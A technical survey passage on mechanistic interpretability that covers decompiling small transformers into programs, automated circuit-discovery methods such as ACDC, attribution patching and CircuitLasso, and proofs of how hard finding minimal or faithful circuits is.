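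Later work studied transformers instead of recurrent networks. In a transformer, an *attention head* lets each position in a text draw information from other positions, each with its own weight. Small networks called MLPs then process each position separately.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extends the MIPS approach with the Discrete Transformer, a model trained so that a program is easy to extract from it. Each attention head gradually learns to copy a value from a single position, and each small MLP receives only two numbers. An extraction program then checks whether a head looks back a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest recent value, and fits a formula to each MLP with PySR, a genetic algorithm that isn't guaranteed to find the best formula.

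The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. Both methods failed at binary division by 3, a simulation of magnetic force and checking balanced brackets. The new method also handled five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS's language did not cover. However, Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules PySR's operators can't express, such as detecting palindromes. They add that carrying information along a sequence may require more layers as the sequence gets longer, which could explain the failures at division and brackets.

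A network's design influences which algorithm it learns. To find the larger of two successive numbers, the Discrete Transformer usually learned a formula in its MLPs, but without MLPs it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head. Both programs are correct, but neither shows how an ordinary transformer does the task.

*Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) gives a clear case of search error in an earlier design of this kind. For many tasks, a person could write a perfect program in the form the transformer allowed, but training didn't find it.

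### Decompiling ordinary transformers

RASP is a small programming language for describing what transformers compute. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformers, so researchers can test whether a method recovers the original program. But compiled transformers differ from trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled transformers use only hard attention and often have more layers than they need.

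In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked with small transformers trained in the usual way. Programs in their language, D-RASP, start with the symbol at each position and the position's number. The language's operations set how much weight to give other positions, average values with those weights, transform the values at one position, and turn the results into a prediction. A three-line program finds the most frequent character by averaging all the symbols with equal weight, using each character's share as its score, and picking the highest.

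Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer with linear layer normalization can be translated exactly into D-RASP. Standard layer normalization is nonlinear because it divides each vector by the spread of its values, so the translation replaces this spread with a constant. Each path through the network becomes a separate variable, which makes the initial program very long. With four heads in each layer, their formula gives 56 lines for one layer, 2,016 for two, 165,616 for three and 16,201,616 for four.

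Even 56 lines have about 7 × 10¹⁶ subsets, so trying them all is impractical. The method instead attaches an adjustable gate to each component and trains the gates to keep as few components as possible while preserving the network's predictions. It prunes whole groups of lines first, so it never writes out the full program. It then tries to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations from a library. The search isn't complete, but for the most frequent character it reduced both the 56-line and the 16-million-line programs to three lines.

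The transformers had trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols. Decompilation counted as successful if the program matched the network's predictions on at least 90 percent of inputs of up to 150 symbols.

| Tasks | Network also worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Network failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

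Decompilation failed for five of the networks that worked on longer inputs, because replacing layer normalization with a linear step changed their predictions too much. This looks like a gap in the language, since D-RASP has no operation for ordinary layer normalization. But D-RASP can express solutions to at least some of these tasks. One of the five networks checks brackets nested up to three deep, and the networks for depths of two, four and 12 were all decompiled. The gap is therefore in expressing how this particular network does the task. A search error is also possible, since gradient training chose the linear replacement and may have missed one that worked.

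A short program may not exist for networks that fail on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues tested this on six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones. They could decompile three of the six when the program had to match the network only on short inputs. The other three still needed their original layer normalization.

Comparing programs can reveal similarities between networks that are not visible in their circuits, because a program doesn't specify which head or layer carries out each step. Ten networks were trained to find the most frequent character, each from a different random starting point. They had seven different pruned graphs among them, but all ten gave the same program.

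Huang and colleagues have not applied the method to a language model. They doubt that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model, but short programs may describe parts of one.

### Rules and programs for parts of a language model

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in the output of each attention head, then described when those features are active with three kinds of rule:

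- A *skip-gram rule* activates a feature when one item follows another, as when "then" comes some way after "If".
- An *absence rule* suppresses a feature when a certain item is present. One feature responds to the end of web addresses, but less so if "twitter" has appeared.
- A *counting rule* depends on how often something occurs, such as repeated uses of "games".

Each rule pairs an earlier feature with a current one, so the number of possible pairs is the square of the number of input features. 20,000 features would give 400 million pairs. For each output feature, the search keeps the 100 earlier features that promote it most and, for each of those earlier features, the 100 current features that attend to it most. It then ranks these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their estimated effect on a small set of examples.

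About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the 100 texts that most activated a feature with random texts on which it was inactive. Few random texts would be near misses, such as a web address preceded by "twitter", so a rule could score well even if it left out its exception. Exceptions seem common. Friedman and colleagues' estimates range from over a quarter of features in the first layer to a majority of the skip-gram features they checked. When they added the suppressing word to texts, the feature's activation fell.

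Some of the remaining errors come from the limits of the rule language, which uses one feature at each position, while attention depends on the sum of many interactions. For example, "If" might matter less when it is far from "then". Other errors could come from the search, since a useful pair may not be among the 10,000. Keeping 1,000 features at each step instead of 100 would help separate the two causes.

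In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used a language model to write candidate programs in Python. Each program takes a sentence and predicts a head's attention weights. The score is a version of intersection over union (IoU), which divides the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights by the sum of the larger.

They then compared each head's program with all the programs written for other heads. If the best program for a head was one written for a different head, that was a search error. This happened for 95.8 percent of GPT-2's heads, and choosing the best program raised the mean IoU from 0.46 to 0.61. In TinyLlama, a larger model, it happened for 99.9 percent of heads, and the mean rose from 0.28 to 0.67.

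Replacing a quarter of the heads with their best programs increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 percent on average. This doesn't prove the programs capture what those heads do, because on question-answering tests, deleting the heads worked almost as well as replacing them until about half of GPT-2's heads, or a third of TinyLlama's, had been deleted or replaced.

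Many heads still had an IoU below 0.6. Python can express any computable attention pattern, so the language itself doesn't prevent a match. A program that copied the network's own arithmetic would match every head but explain nothing. For these heads, either the search missed a good short program or none exists, and we can't tell which from a low score.

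## Greedy search for circuits and the parts it leaves out

The programs that Hayes, Li and Andreas fitted to attention heads describe what individual heads do, but not which heads a model needs for a particular task. Circuit discovery searches for those components, but people, or more recently language-model agents, usually still have to work out what each one does.

A network with n components has 2ⁿ possible circuits. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of heads. Researchers often search over the edges between components instead. One detailed graph of GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges, so the number of possible circuits has 9,911 digits. Practical methods therefore test components one at a time or estimate the importance of all of them at once.

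### Removing one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC to automate a process that researchers had carried out by hand. In one test, the prompt describes John and Mary going to a store and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 small completes with "John". The replacement activations come from altered prompts that use the names Alice, Bob and Charlie.

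ACDC scores a circuit by its *KL divergence* from the full model. This number measures how far the circuit's probabilities for the next word are from the model's, and it is zero when they are identical. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph as the circuit.
2. Go to the output node and take one of the edges leading into it.
3. Replace the value that this edge carries with its value on the altered prompt, and run the model.
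4. If the KL divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat for the node's other edges, then for earlier nodes, until the search reaches the input.

ACDC's search is greedy because it never restores an edge it has removed. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every edge. The detailed graph of GPT-2 small would therefore take about 33,000 runs over the prompts. Conmy and colleagues completed a search of a coarser graph with 50 prompts in eight minutes on one graphics card, but some of their larger searches took several hours.

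The threshold controls the size of the circuit. In a small model that completes Python documentation, a threshold of 0.095 left 34 of 1,377 edges and a KL divergence of 1.2. A threshold of 0.005 left 258 edges and a divergence of 0.33, and the larger circuit included a supporting head that the smaller one lacked. The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. At a threshold of 0.0575, removing 1,000 edges could in principle raise the divergence by up to 57.5.

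The result can also depend on the order of the tests. ACDC normally tests the heads in a layer from the highest-numbered to the lowest. In a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by reversing this order.

ACDC's early results were encouraging. On the task with John and Mary, it kept nine heads, all among the 26 that researchers had earlier identified by hand, and those nine were enough to complete the task. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17, it kept 68 edges, all in the circuit found by hand.

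ACDC's results varied greatly with the score and the replacement activations. Conmy and colleagues measured how well it separated edges inside the known circuit from edges outside it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For the John and Mary task, ACDC got 0.87 when the score was KL divergence and 0.59 when it was the model's margin between the two names. For a transformer compiled by Tracr to reverse a list, it got 0.20 when the replacement activations came from altered inputs and 1.00 when they were zeros. The compiled network's circuit is known exactly, but circuits found by hand are a less reliable standard because the people who found them may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones.

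### Cheaper ways to choose the edges

*Attribution patching* estimates the effect of a replacement without carrying it out. Let a be a component's activation on the normal prompt, a′ its activation on the altered one, and M the measure of the behaviour. The estimate is

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

The gradient ∂M/∂a is the rate at which M changes with the activation, so the formula assumes that M keeps changing at that rate from a to a′. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component on a pair of prompts. By comparison, the language model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and testing them exactly would take a separate forward pass for each one.

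Syed, Rager and Conmy applied attribution patching to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), ranks all edges by the size of their estimated effect and keeps the top k. It can't use KL divergence as its measure, because the divergence is at its minimum before anything is replaced, so the gradient is zero and every edge would get an estimate of zero. A later variant, EAP-IG, reduces the error of the linear approximation by taking gradients at several points between the normal and altered inputs.

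Another approach is to learn a *mask*, a set of adjustable gates like those that Huang and colleagues trained to shorten their D-RASP programs. Here, a gate of 1 keeps a component's normal activation, 0 replaces it with the altered one, and values in between mix the two. After training, the method rounds each gate to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method of this kind, Subnetwork Probing, for comparison with ACDC. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) puts the gates on edges instead of nodes and applies the method to a 13-billion-parameter model.

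Learned masks can change many components at once, so they can find combinations that ACDC would never test. But training follows the gradient of a score with many local optima, so it may end at a mask that small changes can't improve, even though a very different one would be better.

CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduced, replaces no activations. It records the components' activations on ordinary inputs and uses regression to predict each component from earlier ones. If X contains the recorded activations, it looks for the matrix A that minimizes

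‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

Each entry of A is the strength of a link from one component to a later one. The first term penalizes prediction errors, and the second pushes weak links to exactly zero. The problem is convex, so every local optimum is a global one, and a standard solver can get as close to the best A as the user likes. For M inputs and L locations in the network with d neurons each, the computation grows as ML(L − 1)d²/(2√ε), where ε is the permitted distance from the best score.

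| Method | Model runs needed |
|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge for each prompt |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, for all components |
| Learned mask | A forward and a backward pass for each training step |
| CircuitLasso | One forward pass per prompt, followed by the regression |

The regression finds activations that vary together, which is weaker evidence than showing that replacing an activation changes the output. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words such as "himself". Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, probably due to sentences in the training data that mention both. An optimal solution to the regression can therefore be the wrong circuit, which is a scoring error.

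### How the methods compare on known circuits

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers trained to contain known circuits, so that researchers can test circuit discovery without relying on circuits found by hand. Yin and colleagues compared three methods on 16 of its main cases, plus a network for the John and Mary task. They counted the edges that differed between the circuit each method found and the correct one.

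| Method | Mean number of wrong edges | Seconds per case | Share of errors that were missed edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 | 72% |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 | 75% |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 | 81% |

CircuitLasso was three times as fast as EAP-IG. Their accuracy was identical on 11 of the 16 cases and differed by at most one edge on the others. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso averaged 2.84 wrong edges but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

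The speed advantage depends on the network and the prompts. The computation needed for the regression grows with the square of the number of neurons, while that for the gradient methods grows with prompt length. Yin and colleagues prove that CircuitLasso is faster than EAP-IG under conditions that require prompts to be long enough for the number of locations it covers, though it may also be faster in other cases. They did not compare it with learned masks, which optimize faithfulness directly.

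### Why real components go missing

For all three methods, most errors on InterpBench were missed edges. A method can miss a component for several reasons, and a wider search would address only some of them.

A greedy search can leave out a component because it works against the behaviour. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of the correct name in the John and Mary task. Removing one of these heads increases the model's margin in favour of the correct name, so a search that tries to maximize this margin will always discard it. This is a scoring error, since the circuit without the head scores higher than the correct circuit. KL divergence can detect such heads because it penalizes changes in either direction. But ACDC found them only when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to about 0.004, and the resulting circuit of 443 edges also included many heads that the earlier study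 had not documented.

Components can also substitute for one another. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which two heads, x and y, feed into

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Both heads output 1, so the result is 1. It is still 1 if either head's output becomes zero, and falls to 0 only if both do. ACDC removed the head it tested first and then had to keep the other. A gradient-based method dropped both, because the output doesn't change when either head changes slightly.

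A backup component, which acts only when another one fails, creates the same problem. Suppose B does A's job whenever A's output is missing. B must come after A in the network to respond to its absence. ACDC normally tests later components first, so it removes B while A is still working, and then keeps A. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour, but disabling A in the network won't stop the behaviour because B takes over.

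The remaining reasons apply to attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues found that it often gives a tiny estimate for a component with a large effect, and they identified two common causes.

The first is saturated attention. An attention head turns its scores into weights with a function that is nearly flat at both ends. With two positions, a score difference of 10 gives the higher-scoring position a weight of 0.99995. If the altered prompt changes the difference to −2, that position's weight falls by 0.88, to 0.12. But the slope at 10 is only 0.000045, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 12 × 0.000045, or about 0.00054, which is about 1,600 times too small.

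The other cause is cancellation, which occurs when a component raises the output directly but lowers it through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent would make it −9.9 and reduce the total to 0.1, a tenth of its true value. If the two effects cancel exactly, even actually replacing the component doesn't change the output, and only testing its edges separately can reveal it.

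Kramár and colleagues corrected for saturation by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the attention components takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To reduce cancellation, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes an extra backward pass for each layer. In a test on Pythia-12B, the correction for saturation produced most of the improvement for attention components.

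They also recommend checking the highest-ranked components with exact patching. This removes false positives, but it doesn't find components that the estimate wrongly ranked near the bottom. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect is likely to be.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a more general correction that includes the curvature of M as well as its slope. They add ½δᵀHδ to the estimate, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score, and a value near 1 or higher is a warning. In the saturated attention example, the score is 6, so the method would flag the component.

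Detecting the problem is easier than fixing it. In that example, the true drop is 0.88, but adding the curvature term raises the predicted drop only from 0.0005 to 0.004. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the change into smaller steps and recomputes the slope and curvature at each. With five steps, it predicts a drop of 1.01, about 15 percent too high but much closer. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82 percent.

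Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature at a component had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the whole network's response. Fixes that consider only the nearest nonlinear function, such as recomputing the attention weights, therefore leave other errors in place. However, Zhang and Wang's own correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes and, as written, handles one component at a time. Patching that component exactly takes one forward pass, so there seems to be little reason to correct an unreliable estimate instead of computing the true value.

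### Six components, of which one is enough

The searches described so far left out components that matter. A greedy search can also keep components that the behaviour doesn't need, even when it measures every effect exactly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows this with a network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six components. It outputs the XOR of all six components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Removing a component sets its value to 0.

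| Component | Value | Network's output if only this component is removed |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ | 0 |
| v₂ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₃ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₄ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ |
| v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ |
| v₆ | x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0 | x₂ |

In the full network, v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ does nothing, so the output is x₂. Suppose a circuit counts as faithful only if it gives this output for all four inputs. A search that removes one component at a time can remove v₆. It can't remove any of the others, because removing any one of them changes the output, whether or not v₆ is still there. The search therefore ends with {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, whatever order it tries the components in.

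Yet v₁ alone computes x₂, and so does the pair {v₂, v₄}, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂. These two circuits share no components, and such disjoint circuits are widespread. To reach {v₁} from the five components, the search would have to remove v₂ and v₃ together, and v₄ and v₅ together.

Hadad and colleagues use the example to distinguish four meanings of a "minimal" circuit. In each case, the circuit must be faithful.

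- A *quasi-minimal* circuit has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
- A *locally minimal* circuit becomes unfaithful if any single component is removed.
- A *subset-minimal* circuit becomes unfaithful if any group of one or more components is removed.
- A *cardinally minimal* circuit has the fewest components of any faithful circuit. It is the smallest circuit.

| Circuit | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Smallest |
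|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six components | Yes | No | No | No |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| {v₂, v₄} | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| {v₁} | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hadad and colleagues present the five-component circuit as an example of one that is only quasi-minimal. But by their definition it is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five components changes the output.

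Stronger kinds of minimality require more tests. A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit by ordering the components and looking for a point at which removing one more breaks the circuit. For GPT-2 small's 32,923 edges, this takes about 16 tests, while a single greedy pass like ACDC's takes 32,923. To guarantee a locally minimal circuit, the search must repeat its passes until a full pass removes nothing, because removing one component can make another unnecessary. In the worst case, this takes about 542 million tests.

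None of these searches can guarantee a subset-minimal circuit. The XOR network is small enough to test all 64 subsets, of which 16 are faithful. A search that started with the smallest subsets, as Popper does with programs, would find {v₁} after at most seven tests, including the empty circuit. But such a search is practical here only because the circuit it finds is so small. GPT-2 small has about 540 million pairs of edges, and its known circuits are much larger than two edges.

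### Proving that a circuit matches the network

In the XOR network, one can check a circuit on all four inputs. An image network has far too many possible inputs for that, and a circuit that matches it on a few pictures may behave differently when the pixels change slightly. This is an evidence gap, and Hadad and colleagues close part of it by proving that the circuit matches the network throughout a continuous region around each picture. For a picture x, the requirement is

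|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of x

Here f_G is the network's score for the correct class, f_C is the circuit's, δ is the permitted difference, and ε is the most that any pixel value may change. To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verification program, α,β-CROWN, then bounds the difference between the two outputs over the whole region.

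The greedy search removed a component only if the verifier could prove that the smaller circuit still met the requirement. A comparison run of the same search replaced the proof with a test on just three pictures at a time. The verifier then checked whether each circuit was robust, meaning that it matched the network throughout the region.

| Images | Components in the network | Robust circuits, sampling | Robust circuits, proof | Mean size, sampling and proof | Seconds, sampling and proof |
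|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 and 2,971 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 and 612 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 and 991 |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 and 180 |

The 100 percent follows from the design, because the search never accepts a removal that breaks the requirement. The more informative result is that the proven circuits needed only about one to three extra components. The comparison probably understates how well sampling can do, since the sampling search never tested slightly altered pictures. Sampling them would take more compute but might produce more robust circuits.

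The figures also depend on what counts as a match. When a circuit for handwritten digits only had to keep the correct class sufficiently far ahead of the next-highest class, 73 percent of the circuits found by sampling were robust. When Hadad and colleagues enlarged the region for the digits by increasing ε from 0.01 to 0.05, none of the circuits found by sampling were robust. The proven circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons, so they showed little about which parts of the network matter.

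In a separate test, Hadad and colleagues required the circuit to work when the components outside it were replaced with any activations they could produce on pictures near the original. Of the circuits found using zeros or average values as replacements, between 33 and 63 percent passed. The proven circuits all passed, but they took up to 5,409 seconds each, and the proven circuits for CIFAR-10 contained about 66 of the 72 filters.

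### When a greedy search is enough

A circuit can be proven faithful without being minimal. Hadad and colleagues show that a single greedy pass finds a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

To see why, suppose the search returned a circuit C that contained a smaller faithful circuit C′. Take a component that is in C but not in C′. When the search tested removing that component, all of C′ was still in place. By monotonicity, the remaining components formed a faithful circuit, so the search would have removed the component, which contradicts its presence in C.

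The XOR network is not monotonic, because {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not. Cancelling components can cause the same problem in real networks. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if three conditions are met. The circuit must pass both of their robustness tests at once, and the replacement values must come from a region at least as large as the input region. Also, whenever some components' activations are taken from one input and the rest from another, there must be a third input that produces the combination.

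Taken literally, this last condition fails for almost any network with several layers, because activations in one layer determine those in the next. No input can produce the first layer's activations for one picture and the second layer's activations for another, unless the second layer's activations are the same for both pictures. Faithfulness might still be monotonic in such a network, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

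Monotonicity also makes it possible to find the smallest circuit without trying every subset. A *blocking set* is a group of components whose removal makes the full network unfaithful. Suppose a behaviour needs component a and at least one of b and c. Then {a} and {b, c} are blocking sets. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, so the smallest circuits here are {a, b} and {a, c}. The blocking set {b, c} also shows that b and c can substitute for each other, which we couldn't learn from a circuit containing only one of them.

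Hadad and colleagues' algorithm removes single components from the full network, then pairs, then groups of three, and records each group whose removal breaks the network as a blocking set. It then computes the smallest set of components that includes at least one member of every blocking set found so far. The size of this set is a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit, so if the set is itself a faithful circuit, no smaller one exists.

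They tried this on 50 pictures of digits, with blocking sets of up to three neurons. In some cases, the greedy circuit was as small as the lower limit, so no smaller circuit was possible, provided that faithfulness was monotonic. The binary search was the fastest but left larger circuits, and the search with blocking sets was the slowest.

The tests are independent, so many computers can share the work, but the number of tests grows quickly with the number of components. The digit network's 34 neurons form 6,579 groups of up to three, while the edges of GPT-2 small form about six trillion groups of exactly three. Each test also requires a verifier that can handle the network, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that transformers remain a major challenge for verification.

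## How hard the smallest circuit is to find, and how many circuits fit

Greedy search can miss the smallest circuit, and a search guaranteed to find it may need more tests than anyone could run on a large network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, for many questions about circuits, probably no algorithm is fast on every network. Even with unlimited computing power, researchers might not be able to tell which circuit is the right one, because a network can contain many that reproduce its behaviour perfectly.

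### What counts as hard

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a network of n = 100 neurons, n³ steps is a million, while testing all 2ⁿ circuits takes about 10³⁰ tests.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

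Adolfi and colleagues studied multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. Transformers contain MLPs, so the results also matter for neuron-by-neuron searches inside language models. A circuit here is a set of neurons, and it is *sufficient* for an input if it gives the same output as the full network when run without the other neurons. The basic problem is to decide whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons for a given input. This problem is in NP, because checking a proposed circuit only requires counting its neurons and running it once. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete.

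Most of their proofs are reductions, which show that a fast algorithm for circuits would also solve some problem already known to be hard. To see how a network can encode such a problem, suppose we want to know whether a crowd includes k people who all know one another. This is a classic NP-complete problem. We can build a network with four layers:

1. One input neuron, which is on.
2. One neuron for each person, which copies the input.
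3. One neuron for each pair of people who know each other, which is on only if both of their neurons are on.
4. One output neuron, which is on if at least k(k − 1)/2 of the pair neurons are on.

Suppose k is 3 and the full network's output is on. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all know one another, eight neurons are sufficient: the input, the output, three people and three pairs. If no three people in the crowd all know one another, any three pairs involve at least four people, so the smallest circuit has at least nine neurons. The network therefore has a sufficient circuit of eight neurons exactly when the crowd has a trio who all know one another. The same construction works for any k, with a limit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons. A computer can check the 166 million possible trios in a crowd of 1,000, but there are about 3 × 10²³ possible groups of ten.

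### Why shallow networks don't help

An NP-hard problem can still be manageable if the difficulty comes from one quantity that stays small in practice. An algorithm is *fixed-parameter tractable* if its running time can grow exponentially or faster in that quantity but grows only polynomially in everything else. For example, an algorithm that took 2ᵈ × n² steps for a network of size n with d layers would be practical for large networks with few layers.

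Adolfi and colleagues tested whether the problem becomes tractable in this way when the parameters are the network's depth, its numbers of input and output neurons, its largest weight and bias, and the size and shape of the circuit. They prove that it is W[1]-hard even when all of these are small, which means that an algorithm of this kind almost certainly doesn't exist. The crowd example shows why the problem stays hard in shallow networks. As the crowd grows, the network gets wider but still has four layers, one input and one output.

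### One input or every input

A circuit that is sufficient for one input may fail on the next. A circuit that must match the network on every input is hard even to check, since 100 yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. The search problem is then to decide whether there is a circuit whose output equals the network's for every input. Problems of this form, with a "for every" nested inside a "there is", belong to Σ₂ ("sigma two"), a class that contains NP and is probably larger. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version is Σ₂-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in that class.

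They suggest that the gap between the two versions partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit passes tests on a dataset but behaves differently from the network on other inputs. The immediate cause is a lack of evidence about those other inputs, and the theorem shows that obtaining complete evidence can be much harder than finding the circuit was.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, gives an example from the related problem of finding the smallest set of inputs that determines a system's decisions. The system was a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to determine every prediction on 510 held-out images, but the smallest set that was enough for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations of values had 15. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives two combinations that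 get different predictions even though they differ only in blocks the smaller set leaves out. Many of the 4.3 billion combinations don't look like digits, so 15 is the right answer only if every possible combination matters.

Simas could prove this without trying them all because each leaf of a decision tree gives a single prediction for a box of input values, so it is enough to compare the boxes. Without such structure, even checking whether a single input is unnecessary is *coNP-complete*. This is the counterpart of NP-complete for problems where a "no" is easy to check, here by pointing to two combinations of input values that get different decisions.

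Researchers had already asked similar questions about biological circuits. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) distinguishes finding a minimal circuit from finding a minimum one, in a model where a signal from one neuron must eventually reach another. The complexity class PSPACE contains both NP and Σ₂.

### Approximate answers and counts

A circuit slightly larger than the smallest would satisfy most researchers, but even this is hard to guarantee. Adolfi and colleagues consider five kinds of approximation and rule out all of them for sufficient circuits, under standard assumptions:

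- an algorithm whose circuit exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons
- a scheme that gets as close as the user likes to the smallest size, in proportion, in return for more computing time
- an algorithm that is always fast and is right on all but a few problems
- an algorithm that is always fast and is right with high probability
- an algorithm that is always right and is fast with high probability

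Ruling out the second doesn't exclude an algorithm whose circuits are never more than ten times too large. For the problem of choosing inputs, Simas proves that even rough guarantees can be impossible. Unless P = NP, when a compact logical circuit describes the system, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a factor of the optimum that grows more slowly than Λ/log Λ, where Λ is the length of the description.

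Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting sufficient circuits for one input is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, and its complete problems are at least as hard as any in NP. The count would be useful because a heuristic search is more likely to find a good circuit if there are many.

| Question | One given input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
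| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits of at most u neurons are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete, but manageable if H is small | coNP-hard, but manageable if H and the number of inputs are small |
| Which circuit is sufficient and contains one neuron it can't lose? | Polynomial time | Unknown |

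Finding neurons that are active on one list of inputs and inactive on another also takes only polynomial time, because each neuron can be checked separately.

### A binary search for a circuit with one essential part

The last row of the table is for a quasi-minimal circuit, which a binary search can find with very few tests. The search puts the components in some order and removes them from the front. Removing none leaves the behaviour intact and removing all of them destroys it, so at some point removing one more component must destroy it.

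Suppose a network has 16 components and the behaviour needs only components 11 and 14. At each step, the search tests the midpoint of the remaining range.

| Components removed | Behaviour intact? | The break lies between removing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Yes | 8 and 16 |
| 1 to 12 | No | 8 and 12 |
| 1 to 10 | Yes | 10 and 12 |
| 1 to 11 | No | 10 and 11 |

After four tests, the search returns components 11 to 16 and identifies 11 as a breaking point. Each test halves the range, so the number of tests is about log₂ n. The method also works if adding components can break a circuit. There may then be several breaking points, but the range always has an intact circuit at one end and a broken one at the other, so the search must end at a breaking point.

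The circuit reproduces the behaviour, and removing component 11 from the circuit breaks that behaviour. But four of the circuit's six components are unnecessary, and the result doesn't show which. If the search removes components from the back instead, it ends with components 1 to 14, of which 12 are unnecessary.

The breaking point may not matter in the full network either. Suppose component 3 can do the same job as component 11. The four tests give the same results, because component 3 has already been removed when component 11 is tested. But removing component 11 alone from the full network changes nothing, because component 3 is still there to do the job.

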